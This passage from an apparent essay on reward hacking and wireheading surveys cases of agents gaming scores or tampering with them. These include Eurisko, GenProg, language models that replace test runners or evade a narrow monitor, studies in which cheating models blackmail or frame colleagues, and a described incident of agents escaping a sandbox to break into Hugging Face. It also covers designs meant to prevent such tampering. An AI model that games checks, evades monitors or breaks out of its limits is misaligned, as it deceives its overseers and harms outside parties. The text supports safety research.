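Nobody has predictions as good as the ones in the table, but a designer might hope that nearly perfect predictions would be enough. Some simple arithmetic shows why they may not be. Suppose she has judged 1,000 strategies to be safe, and each judgement has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

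so there is a 63% chance that at least one unsafe strategy is on her list.

A robot that chose from the list at random would pick an unsafe strategy about once in 1,000 tries. A robot that looks for the highest reward will pick an unsafe strategy whenever one on the list earns a higher reward than the safe ones. If unsafe strategies always do, the risk is 63% instead of 0.1%. If only one in ten does, the risk is still about 10%. Unsafe strategies that involve the reward channel are especially likely to earn a higher reward, because an agent that controls the channel can give itself the maximum.

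To be 99% sure that the whole list is safe, she could be wrong about only one strategy in 100,000. A more capable agent makes this harder by considering more strategies. With 10,000 strategies on the list and the original error rate, the chance that she makes no mistakes falls to about 1 in 22,000.

The assumption of independence is important and probably false. An owner who forgets that the robot's arm can reach the camera will misjudge the photograph, the towel and the pot of paint together. Suppose the 1,000 strategies fall into ten groups of 100, and she has a 0.1% chance of misjudging each whole group. The chance of no mistake is then 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. The average number of misjudged strategies is still one, but she now misjudges them 100 at a time, so preventing one leaves 99 others. A shared cause also lets her rule out a whole group at once, in this case by putting the camera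 out of reach.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the same effect without the numbers. A program that learns to play a video game for points will stop playing as the designers intended if it finds a glitch that gives more points. A better learner is more likely to find the glitch, so improving the system can make its behaviour worse. They conclude that, in the long term, a safety method should not depend on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

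### Actions that designers did not foresee

One of the oldest recorded cases comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built to discover useful rules of thumb in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. The program gave each rule a "worth", tracked how well the rules performed, and wrote new ones. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first rules it wrote, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, 999. His group was excited but could not work out what the rule did so well. In fact, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

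H59 falsified a record that the program used to rate its rules, which is an example of what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering. Eurisko generated many rules and kept the ones with high ratings, so H59 could succeed without a plan or any concept of worth. Lenat had wanted the program to improve itself, so he had given its rules full access to its code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally put a small part of the code where the rules could not change it.

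Lehman and colleagues collected similar stories about GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. In one project, GenProg was used to fix a list-sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. This is reward gaming, since the tests worked as written.

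Another GenProg project ended in something closer to wireheading. The scoring program compared each candidate's output with the right answers, stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and with them missing, the scoring program gave every candidate full marks.

A designer may also fail to foresee an action because she does not know about a fault in her own equipment. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to bring aircraft to a smooth stop on the deck of a carrier. The highest-scoring solutions applied an enormous force to the aircraft. The simulator could not store such a large number and sometimes recorded it as zero, so a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart received a perfect score.

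Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 most striking stories from 90 submissions, so their collection shows that such surprises happen in many kinds of project, but doesn't show how often. More recently, they have also happened to researchers who expected cheating. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov designed a set of coding tasks so that no single cheat would work on all of them. All the tasks had in common was that every test ran as a command and reported success or failure. The model gpt-oss-120b learned to replace the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always reported success.

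### What training teaches

Researchers also find it hard to predict what a system will learn from its rewards. For example, nobody has established why Anthropic's Hacker-Opus misbehaved mostly on graded tasks.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also, unexpectedly, did things that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced a similar result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download. They took 103 coding problems, changed the tests so that correct solutions would fail, and gave the model instructions that described some ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They trained the model four or five times under each set of conditions. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so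 almost every time.

They then looked for misbehaviour unrelated to coding. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors AI models. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. An automated auditor tested it in 101 more scenarios. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

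Jose and Stastny also tested whether they could prevent this in advance. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when someone argued against it. But after learning to cheat, models trained on the documents misbehaved more than models not trained on them, with combined misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A much simpler method, stating in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable, did work. Those models still cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

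Yudelson and Ivanov got quite different results when they trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of tasks without telling them how to cheat. Both models learned to cheat but showed almost no other misbehaviour. The researchers then tried to produce some by adding an instruction saying that cheating was a sign of a broken and unsafe model. The model soon went back to cheating, and its other behaviour hardly changed. The cheating also spread less than they had expected. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried the first trick they came up with and then gave up.

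Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute got mixed results from four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version of the experiment, they trained the same small model twice, changing only the random seed. One copy framed the colleague in 65% of trials and the other in 39%. The figures for a larger model were 25% and 15%. In the same version, gpt-oss-120b did not learn to cheat at all. It did learn when its instructions described the cheats, but its other misbehaviour barely increased.

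Teaching a model firm principles first may not stop it from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, and then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks. Without the rules, the model's cheating rate on one test rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the rules also learned to cheat on coding, but they cheated less than the model without them on text tasks that did not resemble the training.

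In a separate experiment from the same study, the researchers rewarded the models for answering dangerous questions disguised as mathematics. The models with rules took longer to learn to do this than the model without them, but ended up answering about as often. They reasoned that their rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model without rules. In one case, the reason was that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". A developer who asked a model whether it accepted its rules could get a sincere-sounding yes and still predict its behaviour wrongly.

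These experiments make it fairly safe to predict that a model rewarded for cheating will cheat on similar tasks. What else it will learn seems to depend on the model, the instructions and sometimes the random seed. A designer who tolerates small cheats therefore cannot be confident that the model won't tamper with its reward channel.

### Behaviour in testing and in use

Armstrong pointed out that anyone who wants an AI to behave the same way in two settings is trying to guarantee a prediction about it. Behaviour can change between the settings without any deception. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He put each new mutant into a separate test environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The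 test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them, so they appeared dead and passed the test without any idea that they were being tested.

Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell on a labelled benchmark, which suggests that language models can respond to much subtler signs. In the most serious incident of 2026 so far that a developer has described in detail, the model behaved far worse in the test than in use, the reverse of what designers usually worry about.

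In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). The models were being evaluated, not earning rewards in training, so they were cheating on a test rather than seizing a reward. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents also tried to make the automatic scorer accept their cheating, which is closer to wireheading.

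OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes errors of all three kinds. The models got around the barriers in ways OpenAI had not known about. During an earlier training run, one of them had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of its environment, and the training had reinforced this behavior. OpenAI discovered the trend only when it reviewed the records afterwards.

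The setting also made a large difference. OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards in customers' versions, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The models' behaviour in either setting was therefore a poor guide to their behaviour in the other.

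The test encouraged the models to persist. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read a public version of the grading program and believed that it would also check how they had found the answer. They had predicted their grader badly too, because OpenAI's version made no such check, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

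### Whether designers can patch each failure

One could reply that designers do not need to foresee everything, because they can watch what the system does, fix whatever goes wrong and try again, as engineers do with most machines. This worked in every GenProg case that Lehman and colleagues describe, where the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain actions. Lenat's protected code also dealt with H59 and with any similar rule that would have changed the safeguard.

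This approach requires someone to notice the failure. In the early cases, people noticed because the scores were suspiciously good or because they had another measure to compare them with. Feldt had expected a hard problem and got nearly perfect landings almost at once. Ofria could see reproduction rates rising outside the test. A designer who looks only at the reward gets no such warning, and a capable agent might avoid giving one. Taylor and colleagues point out that if a system knows its designers will repair a flaw in its objective, it has a reason to hide it.

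People also have to be able to undo the failure. When GenProg deleted the answer files, the researchers lost some time. OpenAI could lock away the model that was mainly responsible for the July incident, but by then its agents had entered another company's systems and copied some private test data to a public page. If an agent does its job until it can both seize and protect its reward channel, the first visible failure might come too late to correct.

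Even a visible and harmless failure can be hard to fix, because when the designer removes one exploit, the agent moves to the next best one. Suppose the cleaning robot has four plans for the hour. Rewriting the scoring program takes five minutes, during which the room still scores 1. Pushing everything under the sofa also takes five minutes, and it gives an average observed score of 5 but an average intended score of 2.

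| Plan | Observed total | Intended total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a photograph over the lens | 591 | 60 |
| Rewrite the scoring program | 555 | 60 |
| Push everything under the sofa | 520 | 175 |
| Clean honestly | 460 | 460 |

If the owner prevents only the photograph, the robot rewrites the program and the room stays just as dirty. If she then protects the program, the robot hides the mess. It cleans the room only after she has blocked every plan worth more than 460. This example has three such plans, but in a real house she would not know how many were left.

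The same thing happened to Peter Krcah when he tried to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it. Some creatures improved their scores almost tenfold by becoming long poles that kicked up their feet and fell on their heads. Ofria's first patch also failed. When he varied the inputs in his test environment, the organisms evolved to do the forbidden tasks only some of the time, so some of them went undetected. He succeeded when he compared each organism's reproduction rate with that of its ancestors in the main environment and removed any that reproduced faster.

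OpenAI had a similar experience before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 5 July its security team began closing the routes that agents had used to get around their restrictions. On 8 July, the day the team finished rebuilding the affected system, agents found other ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

The clearest experiment on patching involves a model that could tamper with its own reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on a puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model submitted both its answer and the program that checked it, and earned full reward if the answer passed. So it could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, deleting the rule about using each number once, or swapping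 in an easier puzzle.

The researchers used a monitor that recognised only one cheat, the use of checks that always passed. Without a penalty, the model came to use this cheat in most of its attempts. When they penalised every case that the monitor caught, the model stopped using it completely, but deleted the rule about the numbers in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before this training. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating and could have concluded that the patch had worked.

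Ward and colleagues also found a patch that did not redirect the model. They left its reward unchanged and added two sets of adjustable parts. When the monitor caught a cheat, training could change only one set, which the researchers deleted after training. All kinds of cheating then fell almost to zero, including those the monitor could not recognise. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The method probably works because training never rewards the model for getting past the monitor. But the experiment used a fairly small model and a monitor whose blind spot the researchers had designed, so it is too early to say how well the method would protect a more capable system.

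Designers can also increase the reward for honesty. On a task with no solution, an honest agent usually gets nothing, so any cheat with some chance of success looks better. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. Suppose a model gets 0.7 for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, 1 for a successful cheat and 0 for a failed one. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time, which discourages many exploits without the designer having to foresee them. The grader must still be able to identify which tasks are impossible. Otherwise, a model that expects to solve a hard task less than 70% of the time will get more reward on average by reporting that it is impossible.

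## Agents that judge outcomes by a fixed standard instead of the signal

A model that receives a reward of 0.7 for honestly reporting that a task is impossible still chooses its actions to get reward. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes an agent that instead judges the futures it predicts by a utility function, a rule that gives every possible future a number. If designers knew their values and could write them into this rule, the agent would seem to have no reason to wirehead.

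### Why a seized signal would not appeal to such an agent

Dewey's agent plans in much the same way as a reward maximiser. For each action, it predicts the futures that could follow and averages their scores, weighted by probability:

value of an action = sum over futures of P(future, given the action) × score of that future.

A reward maximiser scores a possible future by the total reward it would receive there. Dewey's agent instead scores it with the utility function it has now. The agent may know that putting a photograph over the lens would bring a stream of 10s, but those 10s affect its choice only if its utility function counts them.

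Suppose the cleaning robot's utility function adds up the room's true tidiness over an hour. The photograph would still produce a signal of 591, but the robot would value that plan at 60 because it predicts a filthy room. It would value cleaning at 460, so it would clean.

The robot might also be able to rewrite the utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied this possibility with the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does depends on how it judges the future:

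| How the agent judges the future | What it does with the command | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the utility function it will have then | Uses it | It may care only about surviving |
| By its current utility function, without considering how the change would affect its later moves | Has no preference | It may damage itself by accident |
| By its current utility function, with a correct prediction of its later moves | Refuses to use it | It resists correction |

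If an agent judges its future by whatever utility function it will have then, no plan can score higher than using the command that gives every move the maximum score. An agent that judges its future by its current utility function leaves that function alone, because it predicts that after the change it would play badly and lose games, which is bad by its current standard. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that such an agent makes only harmless changes to itself, meaning that its later versions act as well by the original standard as the original agent would have.

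The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do. It holds for any initial utility function, even a bad one, so designers can remove the agent's incentive to change that function without knowing their own values. The proof covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs, so the agent could still alter the chess program to report a win.

### What a causal diagram can rule out

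To find such gaps, researchers draw causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions could affect its reward. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal in terms of cause and effect. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Both effects have to follow the arrows, so the agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if it lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. The cleaning robot has at least these paths:

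- action → room → picture → reward
- action → view from the lens → picture → reward
- action → scoring program → reward

The owner wants the robot to use only the path through the room. If she can redesign the robot so that no path runs through the scoring program, the robot will have no instrumental goal of rewriting that program, however intelligent it is.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave a more precise definition for an agent that makes a single decision. In their example, an algorithm chooses posts to get clicks from a user. A post can get clicks directly or by changing the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. To isolate the effect of opinions, they asked how many clicks the usual post would get if the user had the opinions that a different post would have produced. If the usual post gets 30 clicks per 100 views, but would get 40 from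 a user influenced by a polarising post, the algorithm can gain 10 clicks per 100 views through the user's opinions alone.

They proved that no rule based only on the arrows could do better than the path rule. A diagram with no path rules out the incentive, but a diagram with a path shows only that the incentive exists in at least one situation with the same arrows, which may not be the situation at hand. For example, a robot that already gets the maximum score for every room has a path through its scoring program but no reason to tamper with it.

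### Rocks, diamonds and three kinds of agent

Everitt and colleagues used these diagrams to analyse their grid with rocks and diamonds, where a and b set the reward for each diamond and each rock. The agent starts with a reward for rocks. Visiting the user corrects both settings, and two other tiles each flip one. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the possible results are worth this much per step:

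| In the goal area | Starting settings (a = −1, b = +1) | Intended settings (a = +1, b = −1) | Both settings at +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rocks only | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Diamond and both rocks | 1 | −1 | 3 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent goes for the largest number in the table, 3, so it changes a to +1 and collects everything.

The other two agents judge every predicted future by the settings in force when they choose an action. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a design that could rewrite any part of its own code. Later settings now have no direct effect on how the agent scores a plan. They can still affect it indirectly, because they change what the agent will do later:

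action → later settings → later actions → rocks and diamonds → reward.

One of these agents takes this path into account. If it leaves the settings alone, it will gather rocks, which are worth 2 by its current settings. If it visits the user, it will later gather the diamond, which is worth −1. If it changes a to +1, it will gather everything, which is worth 1. It therefore avoids the user and the other tiles, and gathers rocks.

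This agent never rewrites its settings, but it does worse by the designer's values than the one that rewrote them. Its rocks are worth −2 per step to her, compared with −1 for the whole collection.

The other agent chooses each action as if its current settings would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user's tile. A wall blocks one side of the agent's starting tile, and the shortest route to the rocks crosses the user's tile. The agent takes that route, the user corrects its settings, and the agent gathers the diamond. If the correction had come later, the agent might have had to remove rocks from the goal area to make room.

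The good result depends partly on the layout, because an agent that ignores later changes neither avoids nor seeks correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would presumably gather rocks and never go there. It would also have no reason to protect its settings from accidental changes.

Everitt and colleagues set out three assumptions behind these results:

- **The settings are private.** They affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read them, the agent might change them to convince the others that it would cooperate.
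- **The reward depends only on the state of the world.** A reward function that gave points for having certain settings later would give the agent a direct reason to change them.
- **The settings reveal nothing about how the world will develop.** Otherwise, an agent might change them because the user's reaction would tell it something useful.

If all three assumptions hold, an agent that plans around later changes to its reward function has no reason to do anything to that function except preserve it. For an agent that ignores later changes, the first two assumptions are enough to rule out any instrumental goal to influence its reward function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real situations may not fully satisfy these assumptions.

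If the standard the designer has written is right from the start, she should prefer an agent that protects it, but if it might be wrong, she needs one that lets her change it. In practice, the learning algorithm may determine which kind she gets without her noticing. Q-learning, a common algorithm, values an action as if the agent will always follow it with the best action by its current estimates, and some analyses suggest that it naturally ignores later changes. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent really takes next, may naturally plan around them.

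### Learning a standard and then protecting it

In the grid, an agent can use the formula for the current reward function to evaluate imagined futures. Most learning agents don't have such a formula and only observe the rewards they receive. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a way for an agent to learn a standard from experience free of reward hacking, then use it to decide which further experience to learn from.

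After each action, the agent records the situation, the action, the reward and what happened next. Normally it adds this record to the memory it trains on. If the reward differs from what the agent predicted, however, the method first trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with the new record and one without it. The method then works out how each copy would behave and scores that behaviour by the original agent's current estimates. If the copy trained with the new record scores lower, the method discards the record.

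One of their tests is a variant of rocks and diamonds, in which a diamond earns 1 per step and a rock earns −1. A switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10, although the designers still want only diamonds. An ordinary agent learns to use the switch. An agent using the new method predicts that learning from the reward of 10 would lead it to push rocks. It discards the experience because that behavior is bad by its current estimates.

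Opryshko and colleagues ran ten trials on each of seven tasks, four on small grids and three with simulated robots. On every task, their agents performed about as well as agents trained directly on the intended reward. The forecasts had to cover a fair amount of training. Comparing the agent's behaviour before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because the behaviour changed only once the agent's own estimates had begun to favour the exploit.

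They also proved that if the agent's estimate of any policy's true value is wrong by at most ε, the method rejects every record that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. For example, suppose ε is 5, and the copies' true values are 100 without the record and 89 with it. The estimate is then at least 95 without the record and at most 94 with it, so the method rejects the record. If the true values were 100 and 92, the method might accept the record.

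The method needs some initial experience without hacking. In one grid, all ten agents avoided the exploit after 300 training steps in a safe version, but agents without that training hacked as much as ordinary ones. The researchers made the safe grids by removing the exploit, so they had to know what it was. They needed less advance knowledge for the robots, because random movements rarely triggered the robots' exploits.

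A learned standard can also be wrong from the beginning. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat in the game CoastRunners that went in circles to collect points. If it had already learned to value those points, it would judge circling to be good, and the method would preserve the mistake.

### When the standard reads false input

A robot that tapes a photograph over its lens can raise its reward without changing its standard. Everitt and colleagues built a second grid to study this case. The agent sees only four tiles above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. When it steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

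Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't help here, because the function never changes and it correctly counts the diamonds in the picture. The only natural restraint is that the agent may need to see for other purposes. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes that restraint, because the agent can cover that camera without blinding itself.

Dewey's utility function could solve this in principle, because it can take the agent's entire history of actions and observations into account. If that history shows that the agent stepped on the fake-diamond tile, the function can exclude the diamonds that appear afterwards. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable function always exists if some fixed policy reliably does the task, since the function can reward that policy. In their grid, it would give reward only if the agent goes one step up, one to the right,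 and stops. But a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly. A more useful function would have to detect the photograph, the towel and the pot of paint from a record of the robot's movements, so the designer would still have to foresee them.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggested applying the utility function to the agent's beliefs about the world. He compared this to how he judges his dogs' happiness. When he can't see or hear them, he relies on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. Such an agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the model.

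Hibbard's main example is an imaginary world of three switches, two visible and one hidden. The switches follow a repeating pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one breaks the pattern. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the hidden switch, and it can replace its observations with fake ones. While it watches the real switches, it can always work out the hidden one, which copies a visible switch one step later. If it watched fake switches, errors would build up without its knowledge, and after about 70 steps its guesses would be right only about 72% of the time. Hibbard proved that this agent leaves its observations alone because it needs them to score well.

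This is an example, not a general proof, and Hibbard noted an exception. If the switches never made errors, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to look at them. It would have no reason to keep its observations accurate, but no reason to falsify them either.

Beliefs are stored in memory, and Majha and colleagues warned that an agent might edit them. Designers can address this by having the agent judge plans by its current model. A robot that considers overwriting its belief about the room can predict that the room would still be dirty afterwards, so it judges the plan worthless. As with the reward settings, though, an agent that plans around later changes may want to preserve its current model. It might resist further training, even if that would improve its predictions. Everitt and colleagues found that an agent that ignores later changes does not aim to preserve its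 model, provided that the model is private and the agent's reward function stays fixed.

### Whether anyone can read the beliefs

Hibbard's remedy also requires the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in one of two states. One model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in an agent that used the second. If the function misinterprets only some beliefs, the agent may get the most reward by bringing about situations that produce those beliefs.

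The beliefs must also contain the information that the designer cares about. Suppose the cleaning robot learns its model only by predicting what its camera will show. If nobody ever moves the sofa, the toys underneath never affect the picture, so tracking them doesn't improve the model's predictions. No reward function could then use the robot's beliefs to distinguish toys under the sofa from toys on the shelf. If people sometimes move the sofa, a good model will have to track where the toys are. The grid with the fake diamonds meets this requirement because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by stepping on the tile a fifth time, which removes all the fakes. Tracking the real diamond's location therefore helps a model predict future views.

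Opryshko and colleagues ran into this problem in a grid where an agent waters tomatoes. A bucket in the grid makes every tile look like a watered tomato. Their method stopped the agent from using the bucket, but only when they supplied a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to someone who wears a virtual reality headset and still knows which room they are in. The result supports Hibbard's idea, but the agent did not have to learn the accurate model itself.

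### Knowing what a diamond is

Now suppose a designer knows exactly what she wants. She wants diamonds, which she can define as crystals of carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. Her agent's beliefs might consist of 10,000 numbers that it has learned to use to predict what its camera will show. She can't tell from her definition which of these numbers represent diamonds, or whether any do.

Hibbard wrote that designers would have to give the agent a specification, such as a description or a set of images, to match to something in its model. He assumed that algorithms for this matching would exist and did not describe them. He also accepted that if nothing in the model matched, the agent would fail or have to keep learning. Everitt and Hutter say that the main drawback of such agents is having to write the utility function by hand, especially when the agent's internal representation is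 opaque, as in a neural network.

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers an AI that learns from examples to build bridges. If it learns to recognise success from camera images, it can satisfy its goal by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. The designers could mark examples of this trick as failures, but they would have to think of every such trick in advance. Demski then considers an AI that learns a physical model of the world and, separately, a classifier that decides whether the state of the model contains a bridge. This AI could reject even a new trick, because the trick doesn't involve building a bridge. If its model of physics changes, it can relearn the classifier from the original examples.

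Because people have to label the examples, the classifier could learn either the concept of a bridge or the concept of a situation that people labelled as a bridge during this training. Suppose the labellers made 10 mistakes in 1,000 examples. The concept of a bridge would fit 990 of the labels, while the concept of being labelled a bridge would fit all 1,000. Even if the labellers made no mistakes, the two would be equally accurate. More examples of failure would not help, because nobody can label the same example as both a bridge and not a bridge.

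Cohen's agent faced a similar choice between the number on the box and the number the camera recorded, but it could hold up a sheet of paper to test which was right. Here the learner has only the labels to explain, so it can never identify the concept the designer intended by accuracy alone. A learner that prefers simple concepts might still choose the concept of bridges, since the alternative has to describe the bridges, the people and the labelling. Demski doesn't think designers can rely on this.

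A commenter on Demski's post warned that the AI might learn to value whatever causes people to label something as an example of a concept, and produce stimuli that overwhelm their judgement. A designer who wanted diamonds could then end up with an agent that aims to influence the people who identify diamonds. In Armstrong's terms this would be wireheading, because the labellers are a narrow channel for measuring whether something is a diamond.

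The classifier is therefore an indirect reward, even though the designer knows her values. Armstrong attributes indirect rewards to designers not knowing their values, but the designer here needs one because she cannot connect her values to the agent's model of the world.

Demski suggests letting people judge the concept as well as the examples. For instance, the AI could describe imaginary worlds that contain bridges but nobody to label them, and ask people whether those bridges count. The two concepts would give different answers. But the AI would have to explain its model in terms people could understand, and Demski considers that a hard problem in itself.

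### Values about things that may not exist

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that this difficulty affects nearly everything people value. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear but want to be real. Someone who wants a friend to be happy would not be satisfied if the friend only looked happy, so an AI should not aim just to improve people's impressions. But the things people care about are parts of their picture of the world, which may be wrong. In Wentworth's example, a person wants ghosts to be happy, but the AI knows there are no ghosts and so has nothing whose happiness it could improve.

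An AI that tries to serve such a person will make bad predictions if it adopts the person's picture of the world, but if it uses its own, the things the person values may not appear in it. Wentworth considers this problem the main conceptual obstacle to aligning AI, and writes that "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult".

The problem is much less serious for diamonds than for ghosts. Wentworth points out that even an alien would probably notice trees, because they form a pattern that occurs in many places, and you can learn something about the others by examining one. The same is true of diamonds, so an AI with a good model of chemistry would probably represent them somehow, and the designer would have to find that representation. Happiness or health might be harder to locate, because it is less clear which physical pattern the words refer to.

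An AI's concepts can also stop picking out the right things as it becomes more capable. *Superintelligence and wireheading* describes an AI with a rough model of what a person is. When its prediction module gains much more computing power, it starts to find this pattern everywhere and predicts that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. If the AI had to keep people content, it might then devote itself to keeping waterfalls content. This could happen without any tampering with the reward channel, and even if the designers had been right about their values from the start.

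Designers might try to avoid the problem by asking people to judge the results directly. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One of these worlds contains a genocide in a distant country. People rank it low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but the pictures usually show no sign of the killing. The AI concludes that people want such things to stay out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but then they would have to predict the consequences themselves. They might also lack the concepts to understand some actions, just as premodern people could not have judged a proposal for genetic engineering.

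## Agents that treat reward as evidence about unknown values

A designer who does not know her values cannot write them into a utility function like the one Dewey's agent needs. She could instead build an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and treats her ratings as evidence about it. This agent would not value a high rating in itself, and it would learn nothing about her values from a rating it forged.

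Suppose a cleaning robot does not know whether its owner wants the papers on her desk filed or left alone, and considers both equally likely. It files a few, and she presses a thumbs-up button. If her ratings are right 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule

P(wants them filed | thumbs-up) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Her thumbs-up raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8. If the robot presses the button itself, the thumbs-up appears whatever she wants, so the 0.8 and 0.2 likelihoods in the formula both become 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

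With a real rating, the robot has an 80% chance of doing what she wants, compared with 50% if it guesses. Forging a rating leaves the chance at 50%, so the robot gains nothing by it. If a fault produced a thumbs-up half the time regardless of what she pressed, the chance would fall from 80% to 65%. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the button working and repair such a fault, whereas a reward maximiser would benefit from the extra thumbs-ups.

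All of this depends on the robot's assumptions about where ratings come from. If it treated a forged thumbs-up as 80% reliable, it could forge ratings to convince itself that the easier goal was the right one.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter showed that an agent with this flaw is no better than a reward maximiser. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent has a list of possible utility functions and a probability for each. In the simplest version, it rules out every function that disagrees with the reward it observes. If it observes a reward of 1, every remaining function gives its situation a value of 1, so expected utility is also 1. Expected utility therefore always equals expected reward, and the agent will seize its reward channel whenever a reward maximiser would.

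In one example, a chess-playing agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that people want it to win and a 1/3 chance that they want it to lose. Losing is worth −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its expected value is −1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 either way, so the agent should prefer that to losing. But if the agent loses and also rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it concludes that people wanted it to lose and values the loss at 1.

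Everitt and Hutter fixed this by having the agent make two predictions about every situation an action could lead to. It predicts the reward it will observe, and the reward it would observe if the signal accurately reflected one of the utility functions on its list. The agent can take an action only if the two predictions agree. After a loss, an accurate signal would be −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, but the rigged sensor would certainly show 1, so the agent cannot rig the sensor.

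They proved that an agent restricted in this way cannot expect its beliefs about values to shift in any particular direction, so it gains nothing by manipulating its evidence. The agent can still learn, which they compare to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change your mind about whether there is any, but seeing the milk should. In a toy test with 20 possible states, a reward maximiser always chose a state where a rigged sensor gave the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with sensors that were not rigged.

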